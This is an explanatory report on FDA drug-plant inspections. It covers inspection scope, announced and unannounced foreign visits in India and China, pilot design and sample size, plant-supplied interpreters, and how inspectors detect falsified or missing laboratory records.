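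The FDA revised these instructions in October 2022. The additions include guidelines on managing risks to quality, the use of remote evaluations, and a section on nitrosamines, a group of impurities that can cause cancer (Eglovitch, 2022, *FDA addresses alternative inspection tools, expectations for nitrosamine assessments in updated CPGs*). The basic method seems to have stayed the same. The FDA's 2023 webinar slides still describe six systems, and its *Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient Process Inspection* (2025), the parallel program for active ingredients, still separates full from abbreviated inspections.

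A more controversial change in 2022 lets inspectors record examples of "mature quality practices," which go beyond the legal minimum. The FDA can use these records to decide which plants need less oversight. Covington's *FDA Introduces Focus on Quality Maturity Metrics in Preapproval and Surveillance Inspections* (2022) describes a worry that inspectors will start citing plants for being immature even if they comply with CGMP. The 2017 instructions already guarded against this by requiring inspectors to tie every deficiency they cite to a legal requirement. But a plant that only complies could still be inspected more often than one whose practices inspectors record as mature.

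### Full and abbreviated inspections

A full inspection normally covers at least four of the six systems, and an abbreviated one at least two. Inspectors must always include the quality system, because the quality unit's files show what has gone wrong elsewhere in the plant.

The FDA calls for a full inspection on its first visit to a newly registered plant, at plants that repeatedly go in and out of compliance, and after big changes at a plant. For example, if the tablet plant started making a second drug on the same equipment, traces of one drug could get into the other, and the previous inspectors would not have looked for this. The field office can also order a full inspection at its discretion. The FDA generally uses an abbreviated inspection for a plant with a satisfactory record, no significant recalls and little change in what it makes.

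The field office is supposed to rotate the optional systems on successive abbreviated inspections. There are five, so inspectors who cover only one each time would need five visits to see the whole plant. At the average gap for fiscal 2023, the fifth visit would come about 15 years after the first. The 2023 slides describe a higher minimum, the quality system and two or more others, which would reduce this to three visits over seven or eight years. Inspectors often look briefly into other systems to check what they find in the quality files, but a good plant's laboratory could still go many years without a thorough examination.

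### Following a problem through the tablet plant

Before a routine visit, the drug center prepares a dossier that lists the plant's products and summarizes past inspections, recalls, shortages, complaints, field alert reports and the findings of foreign regulators. Inspectors use the product list to choose what to examine, starting with drugs that are hard to make well, such as those with a very low dose. If a 200-milligram tablet contains 0.1 milligrams of active ingredient, workers must spread one part evenly through 2,000, and a small failure in blending could leave some tablets with twice the dose of others. A product such as calamine lotion gets a lower priority because mistakes are less likely to hurt anyone.

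Suppose the imagined tablet plant has a good record and is due for an abbreviated inspection of its quality and materials systems. The dossier shows seven complaints about chipped tablets in the past year, up from one the year before. Inspectors review the quality system thoroughly before entering the production areas at some plants and do both at once at others. Here they start with the files, because the complaints give them something to look for.

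Investigators check that the quality unit has approved the plant's procedures, then read the plant's records of its own problems. CGMP requires a review of every product at least once a year. The plant's review of its blood pressure tablet covers 30 batches. Six of them yielded about 94 percent, below the plant's own limit of 96 percent. In a batch of 2 million tablets, a 94 percent yield means 120,000 tablets, or 24 kilograms of powder, did not reach the end of the line. The plant investigated each of the six batches separately and blamed operator error every time.

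Six identical explanations are suspicious, so the inspectors ask for the records of three low-yield batches and three normal ones. All three low-yield batches went through the same press. According to its maintenance log, a mechanic fitted a part from a new supplier in May, shortly before the first bad batch. Staff should have assessed this change before using the press again, but the quality unit has no record of it. The new part may be chipping the tablets. If so, the plant threw away most of the damaged ones, which lowered the yields, and the complaints are about some that reached patients.

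The inspection has now moved into the production and equipment systems, neither of which was in the plan. The FDA allows inspectors to follow a lead into other systems but does not count this as full coverage of them. For that, the inspectors can ask the field office to turn the visit into a full inspection, which objectionable conditions like these justify. They would then want to know which other drugs used the press and whether staff had skipped the assessment for other repairs. They should also watch people at work where they can, because a good written procedure doesn't show that anyone follows it.

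In this example, the plant honestly recorded the low yields, the complaints and the repair, so the inspectors only had to connect them. The method works much less well if staff leave bad batches out of the annual review, because inspectors use that review to decide where to look.

### For-cause inspections

A for-cause inspection is prompted by a known or suspected problem, so inspectors can focus on it from the start. They may examine anywhere from one system to all six.

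For-cause inspections made up just under 10 percent of the FDA's combined drug and device inspections in fiscal 2025. The share was 14 percent in India, 9 percent in the United States and 3 percent in China. The difference between India and China may not mean much, since the mix of drug and device inspections may differ between the two countries.

Some for-cause inspections follow up on whether a company has kept its promises. Suppose the FDA took action against the tablet plant, and the company replied that it had replaced the faulty part, retrained its mechanics and reopened the six investigations. Inspectors can look at the press and the training records, but the yields and complaints since the repair are better evidence. If yields are still at 94 percent, either the repair failed or the part was never the cause. The inspectors would also check whether the quality unit had assessed later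 repairs to other machines, because the company could fix this press and still let other repairs go unassessed.

Before a follow-up visit, the company knows which problems the inspectors will ask about, and it has a strong incentive to prepare those areas well. The field office can add other systems to the visit, and probably should if the original violations suggested that the quality unit was not doing its job.

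For-cause inspections also tend to come late, since somebody has to notice a problem first. Patients can report a chipped tablet, but they can't tell when a tablet contains only 80 percent of the labeled dose. In the eye drop outbreak, the FDA was investigating infections that had already happened. Routine inspections give the FDA a chance to find a problem before anyone complains.

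## Announced and unannounced visits

FDA inspectors almost always arrive at American drug plants without warning. If the imagined tablet plant were in New Jersey, its managers would probably learn of a routine visit when the inspectors showed their credentials at the front desk. Managers of the same plant in India or China might get 12 weeks' notice. US law does not require this difference. FDA officials told GAO in 2019 that they were allowed to visit foreign plants unannounced but generally chose not to.

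The amount of notice depended largely on where the inspector was based. The FDA gave GAO these estimates for fiscal 2018:

| Inspector's base | Usual notice | Drug inspections they took part in |
|---|---|---|
| China office | 5 business days for routine visits, none for for-cause visits | 27% of those in China |
| India office | 3 to 5 days, sometimes 30 minutes | 10% of those in India |
| United States | About 12 weeks | 90% in India, about 75% in China, all of those elsewhere abroad |

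The FDA could only estimate because its database did not record whether a visit had been announced. The agency added a field for this in June 2020, according to GAO. Before then, it had no systematic way to compare what inspectors found with and without notice.

The FDA also announces visits to American plants in certain programs so that the right records and people will be available. In July 2020, it began announcing all its inspections because of COVID-19.

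### What a plant can do with 12 weeks

Some preparation is harmless. If the tablet plant cleans its presses because inspectors are coming, patients get tablets from clean presses, at least for a while. But the inspectors may conclude that the presses are always that clean. Managers can also rehearse answers with their staff and choose who will be on shift.

Changes to records are more serious. In the earlier example of the chipped tablets, the quality unit had no record of assessing the May repair to the press. With 12 weeks' notice, someone could write the missing assessment, date it May and put it in the file. Inspectors who found the repair and a signed assessment might well move on. If the plant had only 30 minutes' notice, someone would have to forge the assessment while the inspectors waited.

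Advance notice is less help to a plant in hiding evidence it does not control. The complaints about chipped tablets came from outside the plant, and the FDA already has copies of any field alert reports. Some inspectors told GAO that they could still find serious problems on announced visits, for example from time-stamped electronic records that show when someone created, changed or deleted a file. Advance notice probably helps a plant most if it keeps its records on paper.

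GAO interviewed 18 inspectors, including all 12 members of the team that then worked only abroad. Fourteen of the inspectors saw drawbacks in announcing foreign visits, and 12 generally preferred to arrive unannounced. These inspectors had the most experience of foreign plants, but one pointed out that the agency had no data showing which method worked better.

There is better evidence that some companies use advance notice to deceive inspectors. *Testimony of Dinesh S Thakur* (Thakur, 2026) cites an Indian maker of cancer drugs that paid $50 million after it concealed and destroyed records before an FDA inspection. Unannounced visits don't entirely prevent this, since staff can destroy papers after inspectors arrive. Inspectors at the Indian companies Wockhardt and Intas found torn or shredded records on site.

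### The case for giving notice

An inspector based in the United States may need several months to get a visa and arrange a trip. The FDA also told GAO that it gave plants notice to avoid wasted journeys, get their help with travel and keep inspectors safe. FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022) gives two more reasons, which are unreliable transport in remote areas and restricted economic zones where inspectors need an escort.

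Notice is most useful for pre-approval inspections. A company that has not yet launched a drug may make only a few batches a year, so inspectors who arrive unannounced may find the plant making a different product. When inspectors need to see the drug being made, the FDA aims to give 60 days' notice for original new drug applications. Three of the inspectors GAO interviewed saw benefits in notice, such as giving a plant time to organize documents and staff for a pre-approval visit.

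This argument is much weaker for routine inspections, where inspectors want to know how the plant normally works and almost any product on the line can help show them. Absent staff are a nuisance, but if a plant can't find its batch records without the head of quality, inspectors should know about it.

The risk of wasted journeys also seems manageable. The FDA began a new pilot of unannounced visits in India in 2022, and GAO describes two visits in the pilot's first phase that could not go ahead as planned. One plant had gone out of business, and staff at the other, which was on import alert, said they were not ready for an inspection. Both times, the inspectors started an unannounced inspection at another plant the next day. On two other visits, inspectors found a foreign regulator already on site, which caused no difficulty.

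### The India program of 2014 and 2015

The FDA had tried surprise visits in India before. The journalist Eban (2019), drawing on about 20,000 internal FDA documents, describes how the program began. Altaf Lal took over the agency's India office in June 2013, shortly after the Indian generic maker Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to falsifying data. Lal reported to headquarters that plants had written memos directing employees to create false records before FDA inspections. Companies also arranged the inspectors' travel and took them shopping, golfing and to the Taj Mahal. Hotel staff passed on the inspectors' itineraries, and executives at different companies shared them in a WhatsApp group.

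Lal proposed giving short notice or none for all inspections in India, and headquarters agreed in December 2013. A colleague, Atul Agrawal, took over communications for the visiting inspectors and booked their travel through the US embassy. He avoided the FDA's India office because its staff had leaked plans to the industry.

The first unannounced visit, to a Ranbaxy plant, was planned for a Monday in January 2014. Agrawal feared that the plan had leaked and moved the visit to Sunday. In the laboratory, the two inspectors found dozens of workers backdating training, cleaning and laboratory analysis forms to have them ready for Monday. A notebook on one desk listed the documents the workers still had to forge. The FDA later sent the company a warning letter and blocked the plant's drugs from the United States.

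The visit is strong evidence that this plant faked records for inspectors. It also shows how little warning a plant needs to do so. Eban quotes an FDA inspector on Indian plants in general: "You give them a weekend, they'll put up a building." The Monday visit was supposed to be a surprise, but the workers had started forging papers because someone had told them about it. If the inspectors had come a day later, they might have found a complete set of forms.

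Inspectors found other serious problems under the program, including birds inside a plant that made sterile drugs. Another plant had perfect paperwork for microbial tests of its air, water and surfaces, but the samples did not exist.

#### How much did serious findings rise?

Eban reports that the rate of inspections ending in "official action indicated," the most serious classification, rose by almost 60 percent. This is now the standard statistic cited in favor of unannounced visits, and members of Congress have repeated it at hearings. But Eban gives no sample size and doesn't say which earlier period she compared it with. The FDA seems never to have published the underlying numbers. It told a U.S. House committee in 2019 that "No formal report or evaluation was completed."

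Sources also differ on what the figure measures. At the House hearing, Representative Greg Walden described a rise in the rate at which inspectors recommended the classification, which agency reviewers can later downgrade. In the Senate Finance Committee's *COVID-19 and Beyond* (2021), the record of a 2020 hearing, Senator Chuck Grassley described a 60 percent increase in the findings themselves. An increase in the number of findings would be a much weaker result. According to GAO, the FDA made 114 drug inspections in India in fiscal 2014 and 204 in fiscal 2015, an increase of 79 percent. With that many more inspections, the number of serious findings could rise by 60 percent even if each inspection were slightly less likely to produce one.

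GAO counted 318 inspections in India over the two fiscal years, including some from before and after the program, so the program itself covered fewer than 318. Suppose all 318 had been part of it and 16 percent had led to a serious finding, compared with 10 percent of the 250 inspections in the previous two years. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4 percent of the time. The evidence would be weaker with a smaller sample, or with a lower starting rate and the same proportional increase.

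A real increase could also have had other causes. The FDA had just learned how thoroughly Ranbaxy had deceived it, so inspectors were probably more suspicious of Indian records in 2014 than in 2012. The agency might have chosen different plants. It also stopped letting companies arrange inspectors' travel when it shortened the notice period, and the travel change may explain part of the increase.

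The program probably uncovered fraud that announced visits would have missed. The Ranbaxy visit is good evidence of that, but the 60 percent figure is a poor measure of how often it happened.

#### Why the program ended

The FDA ended the program in August 2015, according to GAO, though Eban and Walden say July. The agency has explained the decision in several ways. It told GAO that the program lacked a proper protocol and evaluation criteria, and that it needed to analyze the data it had collected. A spokesperson told a journalist that the FDA had stopped "after evaluation of the pilot," which is hard to reconcile with what the agency told the House committee. Janet Woodcock, then head of the drug center, testified that the India office had decided to end its own initiative and that she did not know why. According to JD Supra, another official, Mark Abdoo, told the Senate that the FDA had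 always meant the program to be limited.

Eban points to political pressure to approve more cheap generics. That is plausible, since Indian plants made about 40 percent of the generics Americans took, but no official explanation includes it. Poor design is a reason to redesign a program, but the FDA went back to announcing routine visits in India and did not begin another program until 2022.

The FDA kept some of the changes. It told GAO that it had stopped involving plants in travel arrangements, including visas and hotels. That change may not have worked everywhere. In 2019 officials still gave help with travel as a reason for announcing visits, and in 2025 the agency said it would clarify its policies on refusing lodging and transport from the companies it regulates.

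### The pilot since 2022

Congress set aside $3.5 million in fiscal 2021 for new pilots in India and China. The FDA planned a statistically rigorous comparison of announced and unannounced visits, as the Pink Sheet's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue Of Unannounced Foreign Inspections* reported. The pilot began in India in March 2022 and later expanded to China, where travel restrictions, a new visa process and new laws on espionage and national security slowed it.

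The FDA counts a visit as unannounced if the plant gets 72 hours' notice or less, though some plants get less than an hour. Announced visits come with at least eight weeks' notice. GAO reports that the agency planned about 250 visits of each kind across the two countries. By May 2024 it had begun 142:

| Country | Unannounced | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| India | 94 | 20 |
| China | 16 | 12 |
| Total | 110 | 32 |

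At that pace, the full 500 would take until late 2029.

The broad definition of "unannounced" could hide some of the effect. The Ranbaxy workers were forging documents the day before they expected inspectors, so three days' notice could be enough to fix a good deal of paperwork. If the pilot finds little difference between the two groups, this could be one reason. The FDA should at least report the results by hours of notice.

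The number of inspectors also complicates the comparison between announced and unannounced visits. The FDA decided to send two people on unannounced pilot visits for safety, but it sent only one person on 77 percent of its foreign drug inspections from fiscal 2012 to 2018. If only one inspector makes an announced visit, the comparison will mix the effect of surprise with the effect of a second inspector.

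Sending inspectors in pairs also uses up scarce staff. Suppose the FDA has enough inspectors for 100 announced solo visits, and 10 percent of them lead to serious findings, for a total of 10. If it sends pairs without notice instead, it can make 50 visits, and even a 16 percent rate would give only 8. So the FDA could catch fewer bad plants even though each visit is more likely to find serious problems. This comparison is crude, because pairs may work faster and the problems that announced visits miss may be the most dangerous ones.

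The FDA does not appear to have published an evaluation of the pilot. In April 2023 it finished an internal evaluation of the first phase in India, which it gave to GAO. The lessons GAO describes from it are mostly practical, such as what to do when a plant has closed. GAO does not report how often either kind of visit led to serious findings. In 2024 FDA officials expected the final evaluation to take several more years.

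### The expansion since 2025

In a press release of May 6, 2025, *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities*, the FDA said it would make more unannounced visits to foreign plants that produce food, essential medicines and other medical products. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, called the existing practice a "double standard."

To support the change, the FDA said it found serious deficiencies abroad more than twice as often as at home, even though foreign plants had advance warning. The statement appears to cover food and devices as well as drugs. It also compares different plants, so it doesn't measure the effect of advance notice. Foreign plants may make riskier products or have worse controls, and the FDA may choose them for inspection differently.

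Woodcock told the House committee in 2019 that about 93 percent of US inspections, 90 percent of those in China and 83 percent of those in India ended in a pass. Plants in both India and China usually had long notice, so notice can't explain why Indian plants failed much more often than Chinese ones. Indian plants may have been worse, or inspectors may have missed more in China, where they were less likely to understand the records and the staff.

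Miller and Zeta give figures for how quickly practice has changed in the two countries. They report totals and percentages, from which the approximate number of visits follows:

| FDA office | Period | All inspections | Unannounced | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Fiscal 2025 | 139 | 65 (47%) | 74 |
| India | Part of fiscal 2026 | 76 | 66 (87%) | 10 |
| China | Fiscal 2025 | 192 | 36 (19%) | 156 |
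| China | Part of fiscal 2026 | 114 | 70 (61%) | 44 |

In India, the office made as many unannounced visits in part of 2026 as in all of 2025. The percentage of visits that were unannounced rose largely because there were few announced visits, though the 2026 count covers only part of the year. In China, unannounced visits nearly doubled.

It is unclear which inspections these figures cover. In June 2024 the India office had three drug inspectors and the China office had two. At the expected 15 inspections a year per inspector, the offices would do 45 and 30. The 2025 totals are much higher, so they probably include food or device inspections, or visits by staff from elsewhere. The figures also don't show how many plants had a day or two of warning before an "unannounced" inspection.

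The change will be hard to sustain without more inspectors in the region. Thakur, who exposed Ranbaxy's fraud, argues that the FDA should station inspectors abroad instead of relying on visitors. An inspector who lives in the country doesn't need a visa for each trip and can stay longer if something looks wrong. US-based inspectors usually visit several plants on a three-week trip, so extra days at one plant leave less time for the next. But in 2024, more than half of the FDA's drug inspector posts in India and most of those in China were vacant.

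### How large a fair test would have to be

The best way to measure the effect of notice would be to choose at random which of the plants due for routine inspection to warn. The two groups should then be similar in everything except notice, as long as the FDA sends the same number of equally experienced inspectors to each.

The test would have to be large because serious findings are fairly rare. Only 8 percent of foreign drug inspections from fiscal 2012 to 2018 ended in "official action indicated." Suppose the true rate is 10 percent with notice and 16 percent without, which is the 60 percent increase claimed for the earlier program. By the usual standards, the test should have no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if notice makes no difference, and an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The number of inspections needed in each group is then:

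(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.84) ÷ (0.16 − 0.10)² ≈ 490

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5 percent and 80 percent standards. The second bracket measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference the test has to detect. Halving that difference therefore roughly quadruples the number of inspections needed.

Two groups of 490 make 980 inspections, which would take the India office about seven years at its fiscal 2025 rate. The India and China offices together could complete them in three years if every inspection were suitable, but many wouldn't be, because some are for-cause visits or depend on seeing a particular product.

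The FDA's planned 250 visits in each group are too few to test reliably whether surprise raises the rate. If surprise raised it from 10 to 16 percent, the pilot would have only about an even chance of detecting the increase. It could reliably detect a rise to about 19 percent, nearly double. An inconclusive result would therefore be weak evidence about whether unannounced visits work.

The expansion makes a fair test even harder. Only about 10 of the India office's 76 inspections in the 2026 figures were announced, and those were probably unusual cases, such as visits timed to see a new drug being made. The FDA can't learn much by comparing them with the rest.

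Serious findings are also a flawed measure because they could fall if the policy works. Some plants will keep better records and cleaner equipment all year if they know inspectors may come on any day. Lal made the same point about compliance more bluntly: "You can't have the month of January as your good manufacturing month." A better test would also include recalls, complaints and laboratory tests of the drugs, which don't depend on what inspectors see.

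The FDA was probably right to expand unannounced routine visits without waiting for such a test. Plants must by law comply every day, so an honest company loses little when it gets no warning. The main drawback is the inspectors' time, which the agency could reduce by sending one person where it is safe. It could still learn something by randomly varying the notice between none and 72 hours.

### Interpreters supplied by the plant

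An inspector who arrives unannounced at a foreign plant may still rely on the plant for an interpreter, because the FDA generally doesn't send one. The interpreter may be an employee, someone hired to interpret or an English-speaking consultant. Fourteen of the 18 inspectors who spoke to GAO in 2019 called language a challenge, especially in parts of Asia such as China and Japan. Seven said it was less of a problem elsewhere, including in India, where more staff speak English and more documents are in English.

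The arrangement gives the company a chance to change the evidence. Suppose an inspector at the tablet plant asks a machine operator when she fills in the batch record. She says she does it at the end of her shift, which violates CGMP. If the interpreter translates this as "during my shift," the inspector will miss the violation. The interpreter might be protecting the company or might not know why the difference matters.

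Eleven of the inspectors were unsure whether they were getting accurate translations. One arrived at a Chinese plant that had promised English-speaking staff, found none and had to interview workers with a phone app. Another said that consultants who interpret can seem to be coaching the company during the inspection. According to GAO, the FDA acknowledged in planning documents that it could not judge how competent a plant's interpreter was or independently verify that the translation was accurate and complete.

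Relying on the plant for an interpreter is also a problem on unannounced visits, because a company with no warning has to use whoever is in the building, and that may be a manager with a stake in the answers. For unannounced for-cause visits in China, the FDA has brought local employees from its own office to interpret. Inspectors valued this, but an official said the agency lacked the resources to do it every time. Local staff also have to keep the visit secret, and staff in the India office had failed to do this before the 2014 program.

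The FDA designed a pilot to test independent interpreters from the State Department in mainland China. It planned 34 to 119 inspections, depending on how precise it wanted the results to be, and would compare how thorough and timely inspections were with these interpreters and with others. The agency first hoped to start in May 2020, but COVID-19 delayed the pilot, and the agency later prioritized its pilot on unannounced visits. In July 2025 the FDA told GAO that the interpreter pilot could not begin until the agency received the necessary resources.

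That delay looks like a mistake, because unannounced visits in China are increasing quickly. In the meantime, the FDA could try something cheaper, such as recording a sample of interviews where local law allows and having its own translators check the recordings afterwards.

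## Auditing the data: how inspectors detect false records

Inspectors learn about a plant's past mostly from records that its own staff wrote. A laboratory may not have to forge anything to release a bad batch. If an analyst repeats a failed test until it passes and deletes the failures, every record left in the file is real. Inspectors therefore have to look for missing records as well as false ones.

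For years, FDA inspectors tended to read paper printouts and not the electronic records behind them. The laboratory consultant McDowall (2023) reports in *Guess Who's Coming to Inspect R&D?* that this is why the FDA missed fraud at Able Laboratories in seven pre-approval inspections. The agency rewrote its pre-approval program in 2010. In an earlier column, McDowall wrote that paper had since become incidental to the inspection of laboratory computers.

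### The ALCOA standard

FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains what the agency expects of a record. The guidance does not bind companies, but it interprets CGMP rules that do. It defines data integrity as the completeness, consistency and accuracy of data, and it uses the acronym ALCOA for five properties that sound data should have. A guide for inspectors from an international group of medicines regulators, PIC/S's *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021), spells them out:

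- Attributable: a reader can tell who did the work, or changed the record, and when.
- Legible: a reader can make out the entry, including anything that someone later crossed out.
- Contemporaneous: staff record each step as they do it.
- Original: the record is the first capture of the information, or a true copy of it.
- Accurate: the record is a truthful account of what happened.

Suppose an analyst at the imagined tablet plant weighs a sample, writes "23" on a scrap of paper, copies the number into a notebook that evening and throws the scrap away. The number may be correct, but the notebook entry is neither original nor contemporaneous, and nobody can check it against the scrap. The number also means nothing without its metadata, the information that explains it, such as the unit, the time, the balance used and the analyst's name. If the analyst types the number into a computer under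 a login that four colleagues share, nobody can attribute the entry to one person.

PIC/S adds four properties: complete, consistent, enduring and available. Completeness probably matters most for detecting fraud, because a laboratory could meet all five ALCOA criteria for every record it keeps and still mislead inspectors by discarding the rest.

### Factual and contextual integrity

In a pre-approval inspection, inspectors audit the data for both factual and contextual integrity. Factual integrity means that the filed number matches an original record, and contextual integrity means that the surrounding records support it. McDowall describes the second as a check that the company has not been selective or fraudulent in choosing what to submit.

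Suppose the tablet maker files a table of stability results, which show whether the drug keeps its strength in storage. The table covers three batches at six time points, and all 18 results fall between 96 and 103 percent of the labeled dose. An inspector asks for the 18 charts, recalculates each result from its peak area and gets the filed figure every time, so the table has factual integrity. But the storage chamber's log lists a fourth batch, which went in on the same day as the others and measured 91 percent after six months. The company left this batch out of the application without explanation, which makes the table misleading even though all 18 results are accurate.

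A reviewer at headquarters would have trouble discovering the fourth batch. The reviewer could check the arithmetic and request the 18 charts, and the company could honestly send all of them, but the package would contain no sign of another batch. PIC/S warns that summary reports often omit the supporting data and metadata, and it advises regulators not to rely on them alone. It says that judging a company's data integrity from a desk is normally neither acceptable nor possible.

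A company can legitimately leave out a result, but the FDA objects if it omits relevant data without giving a scientific justification. The agency also treats missing records and unexplained losses of ingredients as reasons to doubt the data's contextual integrity, even if nobody has found a failed test.

Contextual integrity is much harder to establish. An inspector can confirm in a few minutes that a chart supports a number, but cannot prove by reading records that no contrary result exists elsewhere. In practice, inspectors can only search the places where such a result would probably have left a trace.

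### Testing until a pass

The simplest way to produce a misleading but genuine result is to keep testing. Suppose workers blended a batch badly, so some tablets are too weak. Each test uses a fresh sample and has a 40 percent chance of failing. If the laboratory reports its first result, it catches the batch 40 percent of the time. If it instead tests up to three times and reports the first pass, it catches the batch only when all three tests fail:

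0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

The bad batch now passes about 94 percent of the time, and the laboratory has not altered a single number. (This assumes that the results are independent. If the analyst injects the same solution again, the second result will probably be close to the first, so repeating the test will help less.)

The extra tests remain in the instrument's records. For 100 batches like this one, the laboratory would run an average of 156 tests: 100 first attempts, 40 second attempts and 16 third attempts. It would report only 100 results, about 94 of them passes, so the reports alone would not look suspicious. An inspector could find the roughly 56 unreported tests by comparing the number of runs on the instrument with the number of results reported.

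The FDA prohibits "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until it gives a passing result. A laboratory may set aside a failing result only if it has a documented and scientifically sound reason, such as proof that the instrument malfunctioned. Even then, it must keep the original result and the investigation in the batch record so that the quality unit can judge whether the reason is adequate.

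Some laboratories have disguised the extra tests as preparation. Before a run, analysts normally inject a reference solution several times to check that the instrument gives consistent readings. If they inject the actual sample instead and label it a trial, they find out whether the batch will pass before the official test begins. The FDA has cited companies for this in warning letters. A laboratory that uses a real sample for the check should choose a well-characterized one from a different batch and follow a written procedure.

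### What inspectors need for each technique

Some techniques depend on seeing the plant, while others need only access to its original systems or records.

| Technique | What it can reveal | What inspectors need |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the audit trail | Results that someone changed, recalculated or deleted | The instrument's own computer system |
| Looking for unreported runs | Failed tests outside the official file | The same system, including its folders and backups |
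| Checking administrator rights | Who could have altered records or hidden the changes | The same system and its list of users |
| Comparing instrument logs with notebooks | Tests that nobody ran or nobody reported | Original logs and notebooks |
| Reconciling ingredients with batches | Invented, hidden or underdosed batches | Receipts and inventories, plus a visit to count the stock |
| Comparing entry times with attendance | Backdating, or signatures by people who were absent | Time-stamped records and attendance or login data |
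| Looking in waste bins | Original records that staff threw away | Physical presence, preferably without notice |
| Interviewing analysts | Habits and pressures that nobody wrote down | Physical presence if possible |

In principle, inspectors could use the first three methods remotely. But if they watch through a shared screen, an employee controls the mouse and can avoid the folder that matters. Inspectors sitting beside the employee can ask to see another folder at once and can notice a second computer that nobody mentioned. PIC/S says regulators normally have to visit a site to verify its data.

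PIC/S also describes an arrangement in which a contract plant works on the computer system of the drug company that hired it. The drug company can then monitor the plant's data in real time over a network. This could make remote checking much stronger, because the plant no longer controls the system that holds the evidence. PIC/S recommends separating the two roles so that the drug company can't edit the data either.

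### Reading the laboratory's computers

An audit trail is a secure, time-stamped, computer-generated log of who created, changed or deleted a record. For a chromatography run, the FDA expects the log to include the user's name, the date and time, the settings that determine how the software measures each peak, and details of any recalculation. The agency compares reading an audit trail to looking at the cross-outs on a paper record.

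Suppose a batch of tablets passes with 95.5 percent of the labeled dose, just above the limit of 95. The printout shows a peak and a signature, but the audit trail shows that the software first calculated 93 percent at 10:05. At 10:20 the analyst moved the line marking the bottom of the peak, which made the peak larger, and at 10:21 printed the new result. The analyst may have been correcting a software error, so inspectors would ask for the written justification and check whether the laboratory makes the same correction when it lowers a result.

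The FDA calls a printout a static record because its contents are fixed, and calls an electronic file dynamic if a user can reprocess it. A company that keeps only printouts from an instrument that produces dynamic files has not kept the complete original record. A printout may also show only part of a chart and leave out a contaminant's peak.

Inspectors can look for unreported runs by comparing the official results with all the data stored on the instrument. They look for trial folders, aborted runs and gaps in a numbered sequence. If injections 1 to 12 and 14 to 20 are on file, someone should be able to explain the missing number 13. The FDA expects chromatography software to save data after each injection, not just at the end of a set. Otherwise an analyst could see a sample fail, cancel the set and leave no record of the failure.

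An audit trail can still list a test after its results have been deleted. Ofni Systems, a software vendor, reproduces an FDA warning letter to a company whose operators could delete files. Inspectors saw at least six deleted tests in the audit trails of two instruments. When the company reviewed the trails further, it found 25. The inspectors' findings proved that the controls did not work, but their count was a poor estimate of how many results were missing.

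An audit trail is useful only if the people it monitors cannot change it. Inspectors therefore ask for a list of users and their privileges, and check whether ordinary analysts can delete files, reset the clock or switch off the audit trail. PIC/S expects the software to automatically record when an administrator disables the trail, since a trail with no suspicious entries is weak evidence if it was off for part of the day.

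The FDA recommends that administrators be independent of the people responsible for the data. PIC/S advises against making laboratory supervisors the administrators of their own instruments, since they have an interest in the results, and suggests using information technology staff instead. If a small company has nobody independent available, the administrator should use a separate, restricted account for routine work.

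Another warning letter, in Ofni Systems' *audit trail* collection, describes an instrument on which all users in the quality unit shared one account that could change and delete files. With a shared account, even a perfect audit trail can't show who deleted a test. The FDA doesn't need to prove that anyone deleted one, because the lack of control is itself a violation.

### Comparing records that staff keep for different purposes

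A false entry is easier to detect if other records cover the same event. An analyst's notebook might describe five tests on Tuesday morning. If the instrument's log shows eight, three tests are missing from the notebook. If it shows none, the analyst may have invented the results or copied them from another batch. PIC/S tells inspectors to watch for discrepancies between the times in a laboratory's reports and the times the instrument collected the data.

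Inspectors can also look for suspicious patterns in time stamps. Suppose workers have to add four ingredients to a mixer in a fixed order. If the electronic batch record gives 9:42 for all four additions, someone probably recorded them together afterwards, so the record is not evidence that workers followed the order. A single time would be acceptable if the order did not matter.

Inspectors can also check signatures against attendance records. A batch record may carry an operator's signature timed at 2:10 p.m. on a day when the gate log shows that she left at noon. The FDA routinely reads records that CGMP does not require, such as shipping papers, when they help reconstruct an activity. A company could object that attendance sheets are personnel data, most of which Congress excluded from inspections. Login histories avoid that objection, and PIC/S expects computer systems to be able to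 list every attempted login with the user, time and session length.

Reconciliation, or checking that quantities add up, works over a year as well as for a single batch. Suppose the tablet plant claims to have made 40 batches, each with 100 kilograms of active ingredient. It started the year with 200 kilograms, received 3,600 and has 100 left, so it can have used only 3,700 kilograms, enough for 37 batches. The company may have invented three batches, bought ingredient from a supplier it did not disclose or made some tablets too weak. If it had used 4,300 kilograms instead, inspectors would ask whether it had hidden three more batches that failed.

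Paper records can be checked by counting too. The FDA suggests that companies issue blank forms in numbered sets and account for every one. If the quality unit issued 50 worksheets and got 47 back, the missing three may contain unwelcome results. Companies should keep spoiled forms on file with an explanation. PIC/S warns that an employee who can photocopy a blank form can replace a problematic record with a neat new one. It tells inspectors to look for ink over pencil and for changes in a person's handwriting.

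Invented data can also be too regular. PIC/S lists repeated sets of data and a lack of expected variation as possible signs of failure. If repeated measurements of one solution normally differ by about half a percentage point, a laboratory that tests 30 batches should not get a result between 99.9 and 100.1 percent every time. Inspectors can look for this in copies of the data, without a visit, though a forger who understands statistics can add convincing noise.

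### Waste bins and interviews

The FDA forbids manufacturers' staff to record data on paper that they will discard after copying it into a permanent record, so any test result in a waste bin deserves an explanation. It may be a harmless duplicate or the original of a record that now contains a different number. Inspectors can also check a computer's recycle bin, and one was checked in front of them at the company with the shared account.

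Inspectors have to be in the building to search a paper bin, and they may find less if someone emptied it the night before. Because bins hold only recent waste, a search may reveal what staff threw away this week but will rarely settle what happened to a batch from last year.

Interviews can tell inspectors about work done before they arrived. An inspector might ask an analyst to log in, run a test and explain what she does if the result is too low. Her answer may differ from the written procedure, or from what a colleague said an hour earlier. She can also help inspectors understand the records by explaining why there is a folder called "trial" or who normally uses a particular machine.

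Employees may not answer candidly if their jobs depend on what they say. PIC/S distinguishes "open" workplaces, where staff can challenge their superiors and report failures, from "closed" ones, where doing so is harder. It suggests that closed workplaces need more supervision and second checks. It also warns that severely punishing one employee can discourage others from disclosing what they know. If an inspector hears of no problems at a closed workplace, that is fairly weak evidence that none exist.

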